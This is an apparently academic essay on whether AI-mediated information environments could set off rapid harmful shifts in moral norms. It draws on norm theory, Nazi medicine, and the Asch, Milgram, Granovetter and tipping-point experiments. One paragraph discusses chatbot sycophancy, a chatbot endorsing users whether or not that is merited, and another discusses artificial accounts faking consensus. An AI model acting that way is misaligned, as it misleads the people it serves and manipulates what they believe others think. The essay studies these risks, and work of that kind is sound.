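# Can AI-mediated information environments trigger rapid shifts in human moral norms?

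## What a moral norm is and what would count as a rapid shift

A moral norm is a shared rule about right and wrong conduct that people in a group follow partly because they believe others follow it and approve of it. Such rules often outlast the people who live by them, but occasionally a population changes its rules within months or a few years. Some of these changes have ended with large numbers of people accepting serious harm or taking part in it. Psychologists, economists, philosophers and historians have studied how this happens. Their work bears on whether chatbots and ranked feeds, which many people now use for news, company and advice, could set off or speed up such a change.

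German medicine after 1933 shows how fast moral norms can change. On 14 July 1933, within six months of Hitler becoming chancellor, his government passed a law permitting forced sterilisation. By 1945 doctors had sterilised at least 310,000 people, according to *The Lancet Commission on medicine, Nazism, and the Holocaust* (Czech, Hildebrandt and colleagues, 2023). Medical students had to attend lectures on ethics from 1939. *Lectures on Inhumanity* (2017), a study of course catalogues and archives, found that lecturers taught, among other things, that human beings were of unequal worth. In *A FASPE Perspective on LLM-Based Chatbots*, written after a fellowship on professional ethics at Auschwitz, Doering and Norman ask how "a modern and educated society" could so quickly drop one set of moral values for a more dangerous one.

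### What holds a norm up

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account of norms in *The Grammar of Society* (2006) helps explain how they can change suddenly. A social norm exists in a population when enough people know the rule and the situations it covers, and prefer to follow it on certain conditions. They must expect that enough other people follow it, which Bicchieri calls an empirical expectation, and believe that enough other people think they ought to follow it, which she calls a normative expectation. Some people also need to expect reward or punishment, while others find the normative expectation reasonable and follow the rule without that incentive. The number that counts as "enough" varies from person to person, which matters a good deal for how a norm spreads.

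On this account, a norm exists only in people's beliefs about one another. If those beliefs change, the norm can disappear even if nobody's character has changed.

Bicchieri (2014), in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, analyses honour killing, in which relatives murder a woman because they think she has shamed the family. The best outcome for any one family is a community in which nobody kills for honour. The next best is to follow the code when everyone else does. Following it after the neighbours have dropped it is worse, since the family loses a daughter and gains no status. The worst is to spare her while the neighbours still hold to the code, because they will then ridicule and shun the whole family. Each family therefore does best by doing what the others do, and the community has two stable outcomes (equilibria, in game theory): everybody follows the code or nobody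 does. Where everybody follows it, a family that abandons it alone ends up worse off, though all would gain by abandoning it together. A norm with this structure could seem immovable for decades and then collapse once people expected others to drop it.

Bicchieri points out that the model has no direction in time, although building a norm differs from abandoning one. The first person to present honour killing as a form of family devotion may gain standing by being ahead of others. The simple model describes the growth of a harmful norm less well than its abandonment, though growth is the more worrying of the two.

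Norms of this kind differ from laws, habits and personal convictions, though all four can point to the same behaviour. A state sets out a law explicitly and attaches formal penalties to it. People enforce a norm, if at all, with gossip, ridicule or exclusion. Official rules can remain in force while people violate them. The Reich Minister of the Interior's *German Guidelines on Human Experimentation* (1931) remained in force until 1945, while Nazi researchers were experimenting on people against their will. A habit such as brushing one's teeth is also widespread, but people would keep brushing if they heard that their neighbours had stopped. A personal conviction doesn't depend on support from others either. Someone may condemn bribery in a town where it is both normal and illegal, but Bicchieri doubts that anyone could predict from this conviction alone whether that person would bribe an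 official when the chance came.

Bicchieri herself raises a difficulty in applying this account to morality. She reserves the word "moral" for rules that people follow regardless of what others do. "Nobody else pays" is a tolerable excuse for unpaid dues, but few would accept "my fellow soldiers did it" as an excuse for killing prisoners. She also thinks most people have absorbed the rule against gratuitous harm so deeply that they don't consider breaking it. If that were true of all serious harm, a change in beliefs about other people would not weaken the rules against it, and rapid shifts would be limited to less serious matters.

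But Bicchieri calls the boundary between social and moral norms debatable, and evidence about how people behave also casts some doubt on it. Even personal beliefs about honesty, which people acquire in childhood, tend not to correlate with what they do. What people think their group approves of predicts their behaviour better. These findings are tentative, because the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) describes the evidence on personal beliefs as mixed, and many of the studies it reviews are decades old and measured loose "attitudes" rather than moral judgements.

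Medicine in Nazi Germany suggests another way around the rule against gratuitous harm, which is to narrow the group it protects. Czech and colleagues describe a new medical ethics that kept traditional duties such as confidentiality, but only towards people whom the regime counted as worthy ethnic Germans. Doctors could accept that the rule no longer covered some people without believing that harming patients was fine. The rule against grave harm plainly depends on whom others count as protected, though how far it depends on what others do is still an open question.

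### Private judgement, perceived norm and public conduct

"Society came to accept it" can mean a change in private judgement, the perceived norm, or public conduct. Private judgement is what a person thinks is right or wrong when nobody is watching. The perceived norm is what a person believes, correctly or not, that others in the group do and approve of. Public conduct is what people say and do where others can see and judge it.

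Suppose the staff of an office joke about a colleague's stammer. One of them privately finds the jokes cruel but assumes that everyone else finds them funny, and laughs along. The next person hears the laughter and draws the same conclusion, though quite possibly nobody in the room likes the jokes.

People do misread one another in this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a survey from the early 1970s in which every landlord said they would rent to an unmarried couple, yet on average they guessed that only half of other landlords would. Some may have overstated their own willingness, since answering an interviewer is already a mildly public act, but the gap is large. Public conduct can also change without a matching change in private conduct. *From Extreme to Mainstream* (Bursztyn, Egorov and Fiorin, 2020) found that news of a local election result made people more willing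 to support an anti-immigration group in public, with no detectable change in what they did in private.

Historians can no longer cleanly separate the three for German doctors. The bioethicist Arthur Caplan, quoted in an article from the Association of American Medical Colleges, holds that most of those who took part believed they were doing right, which is a claim about private judgement. Czech and colleagues also stress professional interest, since the Nazi Party promised to champion non-Jewish doctors and drive out their Jewish competitors. Between 50 and 65% of German physicians had joined the party by 1945, but membership is public conduct and could reflect either belief or self-interest. Fear explains less than one might expect, because many doctors in private practice did not report their patients for sterilisation, and the historians know of no documented case in which a doctor suffered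 for it.

The distinction also limits what an experiment can establish. If a chatbot changes people's answers on an anonymous questionnaire, it has changed their private judgement, at least for the moment. This doesn't show that they now expect their neighbours to agree, or that they would say the same thing at a public meeting.

### Rapid and harmful

A shift is rapid when a population's perceived norm and public conduct change within months or a few years. This limit mostly rules out change that happens because older people die and younger people with other views replace them, which can shift a country's opinion a great deal over forty years but very little over three. In a rapid shift, the same people must see the norm differently and act differently, whether or not their private judgement has changed. The population must be something like a profession, a town or a country, so a few dozen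 converts on an internet forum would not count.

It is harder to decide when the shift began, because the change took months if measured by conduct but decades if measured from the first proposals. Indiana passed a sterilisation law in 1907 and Denmark passed one in 1929. In Germany, a lawyer and a psychiatrist publicly called in 1920 for the law to permit the killing of people with severe mental illness and disabilities, and a draft law of 1932 provided for voluntary sterilisation. The ideas were therefore old by 1933, but now the German state compelled sterilisation and most of the profession carried it out.

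Conduct is the better starting point, because harm begins there. But a norm change that seems to happen overnight still has to be explained partly by the long preparation before it, and the same influence might have much less effect in a society without that preparation. After Germany annexed Austria in March 1938, the authorities took a few months to introduce anti-Jewish measures that had taken several years to build up in Germany. These were acts of government, however, and government policy can change faster than a population's sense of what is acceptable.

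A norm counts as harmful here, whoever proposed it, if it permits, excuses or demands killing, injuring or persecuting people, or stripping them of basic rights that everyone else keeps. Czech and colleagues arrive at a similar standard for medicine, that practice and research should put the human rights of individuals first. The definition does not depend on party politics, and party labels would be a poor guide, since support for eugenics ran across the political and religious spectrum. Forced sterilisation meets this definition both in Nazi Germany and in the United States, where states forcibly sterilised at least 64,000 people under laws the last of which fell into disuse only in the mid-1970s.

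It is not enough either that a group has a code of ethics, since German medical students were learning one in 1939. *Lectures on Inhumanity* concludes that medicine has no "eternal values" to rely on, and that politics can largely determine what doctors think their calling requires. If so, the standard has to come from outside the group being judged. By that standard, a swing of opinion on taxes or the level of immigration is not a harmful shift, whichever side gains. A new tolerance for beating up immigrants, or people who campaign against immigration, would be a harmful shift.

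The same processes also produce changes that most people welcome. Smoking in public without asking permission was once ordinary and became unacceptable. Communities give up honour killing through the same kind of mutual expectation that kept the practice going. Speed alone is therefore not evidence of harm, and a safeguard that slowed every change of norm would also prolong some very bad norms.

### The AI channels and the argument

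AI systems could reach these beliefs and expectations through three channels.

- **Chatbots** are programs that hold conversations. Most now run on large language models, systems that learn from huge amounts of text to produce more of it. A chatbot deals mostly with one person at a time and out of sight of others, so its most direct effect would be on private judgement.
- **Recommender systems** select and order what each user sees, usually by predicted engagement, meaning the chance that the user will click, watch or reply. A feed that shows some opinions constantly and others hardly ever can change what its users take to be common or approved, without anyone arguing for anything.
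- **Artificial accounts** are social media profiles that pose as independent people while software or a hidden operator runs them. In numbers they can create synthetic consensus, a false appearance of wide agreement.

In practice, the channels work together. A language model can write posts for a thousand artificial accounts, and a recommender system then determines how many people see the posts.

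Doering and Norman are mainly concerned with chatbot sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users or endorse their conduct whether or not it is merited. Their first experiment tested something narrower, whether models give the same advice when an ethical dilemma is reworded. One dilemma asked whether a researcher who finished a joint paper alone should let her sick co-author be listed first. GPT-4 and four other models gave the same recommendation every time, while the older GPT-3.5-turbo averaged 73% agreement. This is mildly reassuring for anyone worried about erratic advice. But no users took part and each exchange lasted a single turn, so the result doesn't show whether a model gives way in a long argument or whether the user changes. Consistency is not obviously reassuring either, because giving millions of people the same advice pushes them all in the same direction, as a change of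 norm would require.

The case for expecting AI systems to trigger or speed up a rapid harmful shift has five premises:

1. Populations have adopted harmful norms quickly, through processes that researchers can identify.
2. Those processes depend on what people see others do, what authorities endorse and how small the next step is.
3. AI systems can change those inputs.
4. The changes are large enough, last long enough and are aligned enough (they push enough people the same way) to move a population's norm.
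5. Existing counterforces, such as courts, professional bodies, the press and open dissent, would not stop the shift in time.

The argument needs all five premises. If each had an 80% chance of holding and they were independent, the chance that all five hold would be about 33%. That figure only illustrates how quickly confidence falls when an argument needs several plausible steps, because the premises are not really independent. Where courts and newspapers are already weak, the same push probably has a larger effect, so premises 4 and 5 tend to hold or fail together. The step from premise 3 to premise 4 looks like the biggest leap, because an effect on individuals in an experiment may fade or move different people in different directions.

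The German case is strong evidence for premise 1, but it gives less support to the argument as a whole because it is weak evidence about what a changed information environment could do without a government behind it. After 1933 the government broadcast propaganda on the radio, but it also used powers that a chatbot does not have. It dismissed Jewish doctors and political opponents, chose the deans of the medical schools and put its own people at the head of the professional associations, so it controlled the bodies most likely to object.

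## Conformity, hidden opinion and tipping points

A chatbot or a feed lacks a government's powers, so it could shift a norm only by influencing what people believe, including about one another. Much of the evidence about this kind of influence comes from experiments that involve no orders or threats.

### Asch's line experiments

Conformity means changing one's answer or conduct to match that of others. In the early 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch tested how far people would conform when the others were plainly wrong. He sat seven to nine male students in a classroom, all but one of whom were working for him. He showed them two cards, one with a single vertical line and the other with three, and each student in turn said aloud which of the three lines matched the single one. People who did this without any pressure made mistakes less than 1% of the time. In 12 of the 18 rounds, the students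 working for Asch all gave the same wrong answer, and the real subject heard most of their answers before giving his own.

Asch (1955), in *Opinions and Social Pressure*, reported that 123 subjects accepted the group's wrong answer 36.8% of the time. About a quarter of them never did, while some did nearly every time. Textbooks often cite the experiment as evidence that people conform easily, although nearly two-thirds of the answers were correct.

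The size of the group mattered only up to a point. Subjects were wrong 3.6% of the time against one opponent, 13.6% against two, and 31.8% against three. Fifteen opponents had about the same effect as three.

Unanimity mattered more. When one other person in the room gave correct answers, subjects made a quarter as many errors. They felt warmly towards this ally but denied that he was the reason for their independence. Errors also fell, to 9%, when Asch told one student to pick a line even further off than the majority's, so a dissenter apparently didn't have to be right to help.

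The benefit of an ally could vanish quickly. In one version of Asch's experiment, the ally answered correctly for six rounds and then joined the majority, and the subjects began to conform about as often as people who had never had an ally. When the ally instead left the room, supposedly to see the dean, errors rose less. If people respond to posts in the same way, hiding the last few dissenters would increase conformity more than adding a thousand voices to the majority. It is far from certain that they do, since a reader of posts can close the page, while Asch's subjects had to answer in front of the group.

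Later researchers have mostly found the same effect, sometimes weaker. *The power of social influence* (Franzen and Mader, 2023) cites a review of 44 close replications with an average error rate of 25%. More recent studies found error rates of 25% among male students in Japan and 35% among students in Bosnia and Herzegovina. One very small Japanese study, which used polarised glasses to show people different lines instead of hiring actors, found conformity among women but none among men.

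Franzen and Mader repeated Asch's conformity experiment with 210 people at the University of Bern, each placed in a group with five confederates (people secretly working for the researchers). The error rate was 33%. It fell to 25% when each correct answer earned one Swiss franc, so a lack of incentive explains only part of the conformity.

Franzen and Mader also asked five political questions, and the confederates all gave the same answer to each. When the confederates said that trade unions should have more power, 72% of subjects agreed, compared with 29% when the confederates said no. The average gap over the five questions was 38 percentage points. This is a large effect, but the questions were mild and many students had probably given them little thought. Franzen and Mader leave open whether people would go along with something more extreme or something that touched their identity.

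### Following to be right and following to be accepted

People may follow a group because they think the others know better, which psychologists call informational influence. They may also want to be accepted, or at least not laughed at, which psychologists call normative influence. Informational influence changes people's private judgement, so they should still hold the new view after the group has gone. If they only wanted to fit in, they have changed just their public behaviour, and may go back to their old behaviour as soon as nobody is watching.

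When Asch interviewed his subjects afterwards, some who had yielded said they had quickly concluded "I am wrong, they are right". Others had taken the disagreement as a sign of some defect in themselves, which they tried desperately to hide. Many had suspected that the others were just following the first speaker or had fallen for an optical illusion, but went along anyway. Everyone who yielded underestimated how often they had done so. In a later version, Asch let subjects write their answers instead of saying them aloud, and conformity fell, which suggests that much of the original effect depended on having an audience.

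But fear of embarrassment cannot be the whole explanation. Franzen and Mader describe an early experiment in which the psychologist Richard Crutchfield asked people whether a society may suspend free speech when it feels threatened. Under group pressure, 58% agreed, compared with 19% of those who answered alone. The answers were anonymous, so the subjects had little to fear from disagreeing. The groups were small, with 50 and 40 people, but a question about a basic right is closer to a moral norm than one about the length of a line.

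Conformity also seems to depend on how hard the question is. In a study of eyewitness judgements with 90 participants, a cash prize for accuracy roughly halved conformity when the task was easy and increased it when the task was hard. This may be because people who badly want to be right rely on others when they can't tell for themselves. Other experiments with prizes have given contradictory results, so this evidence is only suggestive. But moral questions are often hard in this way, and measurement can't settle them. A conscientious person who isn't sure what is right might therefore adopt a bad norm from other people sincerely, not to please them.

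A private conversation with a chatbot has no audience of peers, so it would have to work mostly through informational influence. A public feed could also work through normative influence, the pressure to fit in with others.

### Opinions that people hide

Normative influence leaves people with opinions that they don't express. The economist Timur Kuran uses the term preference falsification for what a person does when expected social rewards or penalties lead them to express a view in public that they don't hold in private. A related condition is pluralistic ignorance, in which most members of a group privately reject a view but wrongly believe that most of the others accept it.

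Bursztyn and colleagues give an American example of each. In 1968 most white Americans substantially overestimated how many other whites supported racial segregation. College graduates express less support for restricting immigration when asked directly than when researchers measure their views less obtrusively, which suggests that some are hiding what they think.

People can hide their opinions without misjudging what others think, and the reverse. In a dictatorship, people may know that their neighbours hate the regime but praise it anyway because they fear the police. But hiding opinions tends to produce mistaken beliefs about what others think, as in the office where people laughed along with jokes that perhaps nobody liked.

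Suppose 70 of the 100 people in a firm privately object to a practice but keep quiet because each thinks only ten others object. Then an anonymous poll reveals the real number. By the next morning the perceived norm has changed, and people may start objecting openly, though nobody has changed their mind about the practice.

Public opinion can appear to turn around overnight because one piece of public news can change what people believe others think, whereas changing their private judgements usually takes a lot of persuasion. Kuran argued that many people in the Soviet Union of the late 1980s opposed the communist regime while believing that others supported it. If so, a referendum would quickly have shown them their mistake.

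The hidden opinion can be the less humane one. In a town where most people condemn hatred of some minority, those who feel it have reason to hide it, and news that many others share it could lead them to express it openly. False news could have the same effect if people believed it.

### An election result in Pittsburgh

Bursztyn and colleagues tested whether news of this kind changes what people will do in public. Between August and October 2018 they recruited 1,600 people from the Pittsburgh area. In the 2016 presidential election, Donald Trump had won the Pittsburgh metropolitan area, but Hillary Clinton had won the county that contains the city, so the researchers could truthfully tell half the participants that Trump had won locally and the other half that Clinton had.

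The researchers then offered each participant a dollar to authorise a donation to the Federation for American Immigration Reform, which wants to reduce both legal and illegal immigration. The researchers paid for the donation, so anyone who agreed made money. To make the organisation's views clear, the researchers quoted its founder's view that European-American culture requires "a European-American majority, and a clear one at that".

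Half the participants read that their decision would stay anonymous. The other half read that individual decisions would appear on a website for participants from the area, with hints that their names might appear too. The researchers never published any names. The percentages who authorised the donation were as follows.

| | Told that Clinton won locally | Told that Trump won locally |
|---|---|---|
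| Private decision | 30% | 31% |
| Public decision | 20% | 33% |

Willingness to donate fell by a third when others might find out among people who heard about Clinton's victory, but it did not fall among those who heard about Trump's victory.

The difference in private donations, 30% versus 31%, is well within what chance would produce, so there is no sign that the news made anyone more hostile to immigrants. It apparently made people who were already willing to donate more comfortable about being seen to do so. There is also no sign that tolerant people felt pressure to donate, since public donations in the Trump group should then have risen clearly above private ones.

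The news also changed what participants believed about their neighbours. Those who heard that Clinton had won guessed on average that 42.6% of Pittsburgh voters would agree with the founder's statement, while those who heard that Trump had won guessed 50.1%. This modest difference in beliefs accompanied a rise of 13 percentage points in public donations. However, the researchers asked for these guesses only after the donation, so some people may have adjusted them to fit what they had just done. In a further experiment, the researchers directly varied how popular anti-Muslim views seemed to be, without using an election, and found a similar pattern.

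The results in the table could also mean that Clinton's victory created a stigma, rather than that Trump's victory removed one, because the experiment compares the two pieces of news with each other. An earlier online experiment around the time of the 2016 election makes this less likely. Before the vote, people who had heard nothing about Trump's growing popularity were already less willing to donate in public than in private. The gap disappeared in the week after he won.

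A norm also depends on how people treat those who break it. In November 2018 the researchers recruited 1,830 self-identified Democrats and gave each $2 to divide with someone from the Pittsburgh experiment. The Democrats were told that this person had donated to the anti-immigration organisation, whether the donation was private or public, and whether Trump or Clinton had won in the person's area. They were not told that the donor had been offered a dollar.

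Donors who had given publicly in an area that Trump won received 88 cents on average, compared with 78 to 81 cents for the other three kinds of donor. The difference was clearer in the share of Democrats who kept the whole $2. When the donation was public and Trump had won, 8% did so, compared with 18 to 22% in the other cases.

Bursztyn and colleagues explain this with a model in which people get satisfaction from acting on their own view and, when others are watching, from the approval of like-minded onlookers. If a view is unpopular, only those who really hold it will express it in public. If it seems popular, some people will express it just to fit in. Onlookers then can't be sure the speaker means it, which gives them a reason to be lenient.

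The two experiments point to a possible loop. When a view seems more common, more people express it and others punish them less, which makes it easier for the next person to express it. Neither experiment tested this loop, because each participant made only one decision. The act studied was also a paid donation to a lawful pressure group, which is very different from taking part in persecution. The researchers also say that private views might change later, as people hear a newly acceptable opinion more often.

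### Thresholds and cascades

In a real population, people watch one another and respond in turn. Granovetter (1978), *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, models this by giving each person a threshold, the share of others they must see acting before they join in. Thresholds differ because people differ in what they stand to gain and in how much they fear the consequences.

Granovetter imagines 100 people in a square where a riot might start. Each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before they join. One person's threshold is 0, another's is 1, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. The person with threshold 1 sees one rioter and joins in. There are now two rioters, so the person with threshold 2 joins, and this continues until all 100 are rioting.

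If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the first person still breaks a window, but the riot ends there because everyone else needs to see at least two rioters before joining.

The crowds differ only in one person's threshold, by one point. Yet a newspaper would describe the first as a mob of radicals and the second as a lone troublemaker among respectable citizens. Granovetter's point is that one can't infer people's dispositions from what a crowd does. One more visible rioter in the second crowd, even a planted one, would have set off the remaining 98 people, which is one reason to worry about artificial accounts.

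The general rule is

r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

where r(t) is the share of the population that has joined by step t, and F(x) is the share of people whose threshold is at or below x. In the original crowd F(0) is 1%, F(1%) is 2%, F(2%) is 3%, and the share rises by one point at every step. In the altered crowd F(0) is 1% and F(1%) is still 1%, so nothing more happens. The process always stops at a point where F(r) = r, meaning that everyone whose threshold has been met has already joined.

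Evenly spaced thresholds from 0 to 99 are artificial, so Granovetter also tried a bell curve. He kept the average threshold at 25 and varied only the standard deviation, which measures how widely people's thresholds differed. As it increased, the final number of rioters rose gradually to about six, then jumped to nearly 100 at a standard deviation of about 12.2. A survey that measured only the average threshold would have found no difference between a stable crowd and one close to a mass riot.

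Whether someone joins a riot can also depend on how much weight they give to different people in the crowd. If everyone counts equally, a person with a threshold of 50% stays out when 48 of 100 people are rioting. But suppose the person has 20 friends in the crowd, 15 of whom are rioting, and counts each friend twice. The rioters then carry a weight of 63 out of 120, or 52.5%, and the person joins.

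Cascades in this model also fail easily. Granovetter considers a city whose people have the same even spread of thresholds, where random crowds of 100 gather. In 37% of these crowds, nobody has a threshold of 0, so no riot starts. In a further 14%, one person has a threshold of 0 but nobody has a threshold of 1, so the riot stops at one person. More than half of the crowds would therefore have at most one rioter, even though the spread of thresholds across the city could produce a riot that everyone joins.

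A failed cascade is weak evidence that a population is safe, because the risk also depends on the number of attempts. If each gathering has a 10% chance of turning into a large riot, ten gatherings have a 65% chance of producing at least one. A technology that gave people more opportunities to start a cascade could make one more likely without changing anyone's threshold.

Granovetter's model explains how a rapid shift could happen without a large cause or any change in private judgement. It can't be used to estimate how often this happens, because Granovetter assumed the thresholds and did not measure them. It also doesn't explain where thresholds come from, and in the simple version nobody who has joined ever leaves. These omissions are serious for moral norms, since a person's willingness to take part in cruelty may depend more on conscience and law than on how many others have joined.

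### Committed minorities

Several decades later, researchers experimentally produced tipping points, the levels of support beyond which a practice spreads through a group by itself. For *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018), Centola, Becker and colleagues recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, members met in random pairs and each typed a name for a pictured face. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. They saw only their partner's choice and did not know how many people were in the group. Every group soon settled on one name.

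The researchers then added confederates who always used a different name. In five groups the confederates made up at most 21% of the members, and they failed to establish the new name in any of them. Some people switched for a while but went back to the old name, and by the last round an average of only 6% of the ordinary members were using the new one. In the other five groups the confederates made up between 25% and 31%, and most of the ordinary members switched in every group. In one pair of groups, the minority that succeeded had only one more confederate than the minority that failed.

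Centola and colleagues explain the jump with a model in which people remember roughly their last twelve encounters and choose the name most likely to match their next partner's. Occasionally someone meets several confederates in a row and switches to the new name. If the minority is small, the next few encounters lead that person to switch back. If it is large enough, people who have temporarily switched start meeting one another as well as the confederates, and the new name starts to produce matches. In the model, the tipping point for large populations is a minority of 24.3%.

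Centola and colleagues don't expect the 25% figure to be universal, although people sometimes quote it as a law of social change. In their model, it rises when people remember more of the past, but stays well below half. Other researchers had proposed figures from 10% to 40%, based on simulations and on observations of women in corporate leadership. The sample of ten groups is also small. The evidence is stronger that there was a sharp tipping point, and that a minority without special status or authority could pass it just by never giving way. Whether AI agents could play that part in a human group is a separate question.

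The more serious problem is that the participants didn't care what a face was called. They wanted only to match their partners, so once others had adopted the new name, it was just as good as the old one. With moral norms, people also care about the content of the rule, and they may punish anyone who departs from it. Centola and colleagues acknowledge that emotional commitment could add resistance. When they built a bias towards the established name into their model, the required minority grew only slightly, but a simulated bias towards a name is little evidence of how firmly people hold to rules against harm.

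### When breaking the norm is costly

Some customs disappear almost at once. For example, *A research agenda for the study of social norm change* describes handshaking as suddenly inappropriate after the outbreak of COVID-19. But giving up handshakes was easy for most people, and everyone had heard the same reason at the same time. A shared reason may not be enough to change a norm quickly when the first people to change face serious consequences.

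In *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020) built such a penalty into a game with 1,020 participants in 54 groups, most of them with 20 members. In each round, members met in pairs and chose blue or green. At first everyone earned more from blue, so blue became the norm. Then the rewards changed, one member at a time, so that each would earn more from green. But anyone who failed to match their partner paid a penalty, which was larger when more of the group chose the other colour, so the first people to switch paid the most.

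The researchers calculated the point at which it would pay an ordinary member to switch:

tipping threshold = 0.5 − 0.5 × b/p

Here b is the gain from choosing the colour one prefers and p is the maximum penalty for a mismatch. If the penalty is very large compared with the gain, nearly half the group must switch before anyone else gains by following. The threshold is 43% when b is 14% of p, and 30% when b is 40% of p. Some people will switch before the threshold is reached because they expect their example to hasten the change, and a sufficiently hopeful person will go first. From these assumptions, Andreoni and colleagues predicted that groups would almost always change when the threshold was below 35%, and that change would quickly become very unlikely as the threshold rose above that level.

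This threshold differs from the 25% in the naming game. Centola and colleagues measured how many stubborn people it took to start a change, whereas Andreoni and colleagues calculated how many people must already have changed before the rest would benefit from following.

The results largely matched the prediction, according to the researchers' article for the economics site VoxEU, *Social tipping points and forecasting norm change*. With a threshold of 43%, none of the six groups changed, and the share choosing green never rose above 20%, even when nearly everyone would have been better off with it. With thresholds of 30% or 23%, 11 of 12 groups changed.

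In six further groups, the members chose the penalties themselves, and five of these groups stayed stuck on blue. Members who still preferred blue set high penalties to protect it. Many who preferred green then did the same, because they wanted to avoid the losses of a messy transition. They were punishing others for choosing green, even though they wanted everyone to switch to it.

Pluralistic ignorance can't explain why the old norm persisted, because everyone knew from the rules how preferences would shift. The norm also persisted when group members saw one another's choices immediately, as people do online. So a norm that leaves people worse off can survive even when they know that most others would rather be rid of it. This gives some reason to doubt that a small group of activists or fake accounts could easily overturn a moral rule.

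A public signal about what people wanted did help. In some groups, the researchers held a poll once a clear majority preferred green. In others, they gave precise information about which colour most people preferred. The threshold remained at 43%, yet 10 of these 12 groups changed. This is encouraging for attempts to correct misperceived norms, but it also suggests that someone could try to manipulate a group by faking the signal. The experiment did not include a false poll, so it is unclear whether a convincing fake would also have moved the groups, or whether they would have turned back once the promised support failed to appear.

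The players in these games risked only money. Switching from blue to green hurt nobody outside the group, and everyone eventually gained from it. A person urged to help persecute a neighbour may refuse for the neighbour's sake, however many others have already joined in. The 25% and 43% figures from the two experiments don't account for that kind of refusal.

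## Authority, and whether people grant it to machines

Someone who wouldn't join a crowd in harming a neighbour might still do so if a person in charge told them to. Obedience means following someone's directions because they seem entitled to give them, whereas people usually conform to equals, who may not have asked for anything. Persuasion changes what people think, and it can work through reasons or through deference, which means accepting a view because of who or what it comes from.

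Obedience, like going along with a group to fit in, may last only while somebody is watching, whereas a persuaded person keeps the new judgement in private. Chatbots mostly give advice and can't punish anyone who ignores it, so research on obedience may not apply to them at all.

### Milgram's experiment

The psychologist Stanley Milgram began his obedience experiments at Yale University in 1961. *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (Milgram, 1963) describes a version in which he recruited 40 men, including postal clerks, teachers, engineers and labourers, for what they thought was a study of memory. They received $4.50, which they could keep whatever happened.

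Each man met an experimenter in a grey technician's coat and a mild-mannered accountant who posed as another volunteer. A rigged draw always made the real volunteer the "teacher" and the accountant the "learner". The learner was strapped to a chair in the next room with an electrode on his wrist. The teacher tested his memory for pairs of words and pressed a switch after every wrong answer, moving one switch higher each time. The 30 switches ran from 15 to 450 volts in 15-volt steps, with labels such as "Slight Shock" and "Danger: Severe Shock". The learner felt nothing, but the teacher had already received a real 45-volt shock to make the machine convincing.

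At 300 volts the learner pounded on the wall and stopped answering. He pounded again at 315 volts and then made no further sound. The experimenter told the teacher to treat silence as a wrong answer. The experimenter had four set replies to objections, starting with "Please continue" and ending with "You have no other choice, you must go on". A teacher who still refused after the last reply could stop.

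Milgram had asked 14 psychology students how many people out of 100 would continue to the highest shock, 450 volts, and their average guess was 1.2. Of the 40 men in the experiment, 26 (65%) did, and nobody stopped before 300 volts. Many of them sweated, trembled and groaned, and 14 had fits of nervous laughter. Their distress suggests that they obeyed without coming to think that electrocuting a stranger was acceptable.

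### What raised and lowered obedience

Textbooks usually quote the 65%, but Milgram ran 23 versions of the experiment, and the results varied widely. In *Meta-Milgram*, Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014) combined 21 of them, with 740 participants, and found that 43.6% went to the highest voltage. These are some of the versions.

| Version | Went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Learner in the next room, pounds on the wall | 26 of 40 (65%) |
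| Learner in the next room, cries out | 25 of 40 (62.5%) |
| Learner in the same room | 16 of 40 (40%) |
| Teacher holds the learner's hand to a shock plate | 12 of 40 (30%) |
| Learner is a friend or relative of the teacher | 3 of 20 (15%) |
| Somebody else presses the switch | 37 of 40 (92.5%) |
| Experimenter leaves the teacher to continue alone | 9 of 40 (22.5%) |
| Two experimenters give opposite instructions | 4 of 20 (20%) |
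| Two fellow teachers refuse to go on | 4 of 40 (10%) |
| Two fellow teachers urge obedience | 29 of 40 (72.5%) |
| Teacher chooses the voltage, without orders | 1 of 40 (2.5%) |

Each version had only 20 or 40 people, so any of these percentages could easily be off by 15 points, but several of the differences are much larger. Obedience fell by about half as the victim came closer. It also fell sharply when the experimenter left the room, even though he had told the teacher to carry on and had left a phone number. Without orders, almost nobody went to the end, so probably few of the men simply enjoyed hurting someone.

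When the fellow teachers, who were working for Milgram, refused, obedience dropped from 62.5% to 10%, but when they urged the participant on, it rose by only ten points, which could be chance. A single ally had a similarly large effect in Asch's line experiments. Disagreement between authorities reduced obedience nearly as much as refusing peers did. If this holds outside the laboratory, an authority that wants people to do harm has good reason to silence the first person who objects.

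Haslam and colleagues tested 14 features of Milgram's experiment together, and eight independently predicted obedience. Firm orders to raise the voltage had the strongest effect. The prestige of the setting did not independently predict obedience, although Milgram's repeat of the study in a shabby office in Bridgeport, where 19 of 40 participants obeyed, is among the better-known parts of his work.

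### Why people obeyed

According to *Participant concerns for the Learner in a Virtual Reality replication*, Milgram offered several explanations of obedience in his early papers, then settled in 1974 on what he called the agentic state. A person in this state sees himself as an instrument of someone else's wishes and no longer feels responsible for what he does. This fits the version of the experiment in which someone else pressed the switch and nearly all participants continued.

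The idea that participants felt no responsibility fits their behaviour less well. Matthew Hollander, a researcher at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, studied recordings of more than 100 of them and identified six ways they resisted the experimenter. According to the university's *Infamous study of humanity's 'dark side'*, people who went to the end used some of the same ways as people who refused. Someone who felt no responsibility would probably not keep trying to get out of the experiment.

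Milgram also relied on Hannah Arendt's portrait of Adolf Eichmann, who organised the deportation of Jews to the death camps. She described him as a bureaucrat who hardly thought about the people on his trains. *Shock Treatment* cites later research that found Eichmann and other perpetrators knew exactly what they were doing, believed in it and showed initiative.

The psychologists Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher therefore proposed a different explanation, called engaged followership. They argue that people commit harmful acts for an authority when they identify with its cause and think the acts serve it. On this view, Milgram's volunteers thought they were helping science, and The American Scholar's *New Insight on a Famous Study* reports that many felt proud to have contributed.

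The evidence for this is mixed. *Engaged followership and toxic science* points out that obedience fell to 48% in Bridgeport and to 20% when the person suggesting the shocks had no academic affiliation. But Haslam, Loughnan and Perry think the lack of firm orders in that version better explains the 20%. In another version, a supposed fellow volunteer took charge of the voltage, and 11 of 20 people obeyed him.

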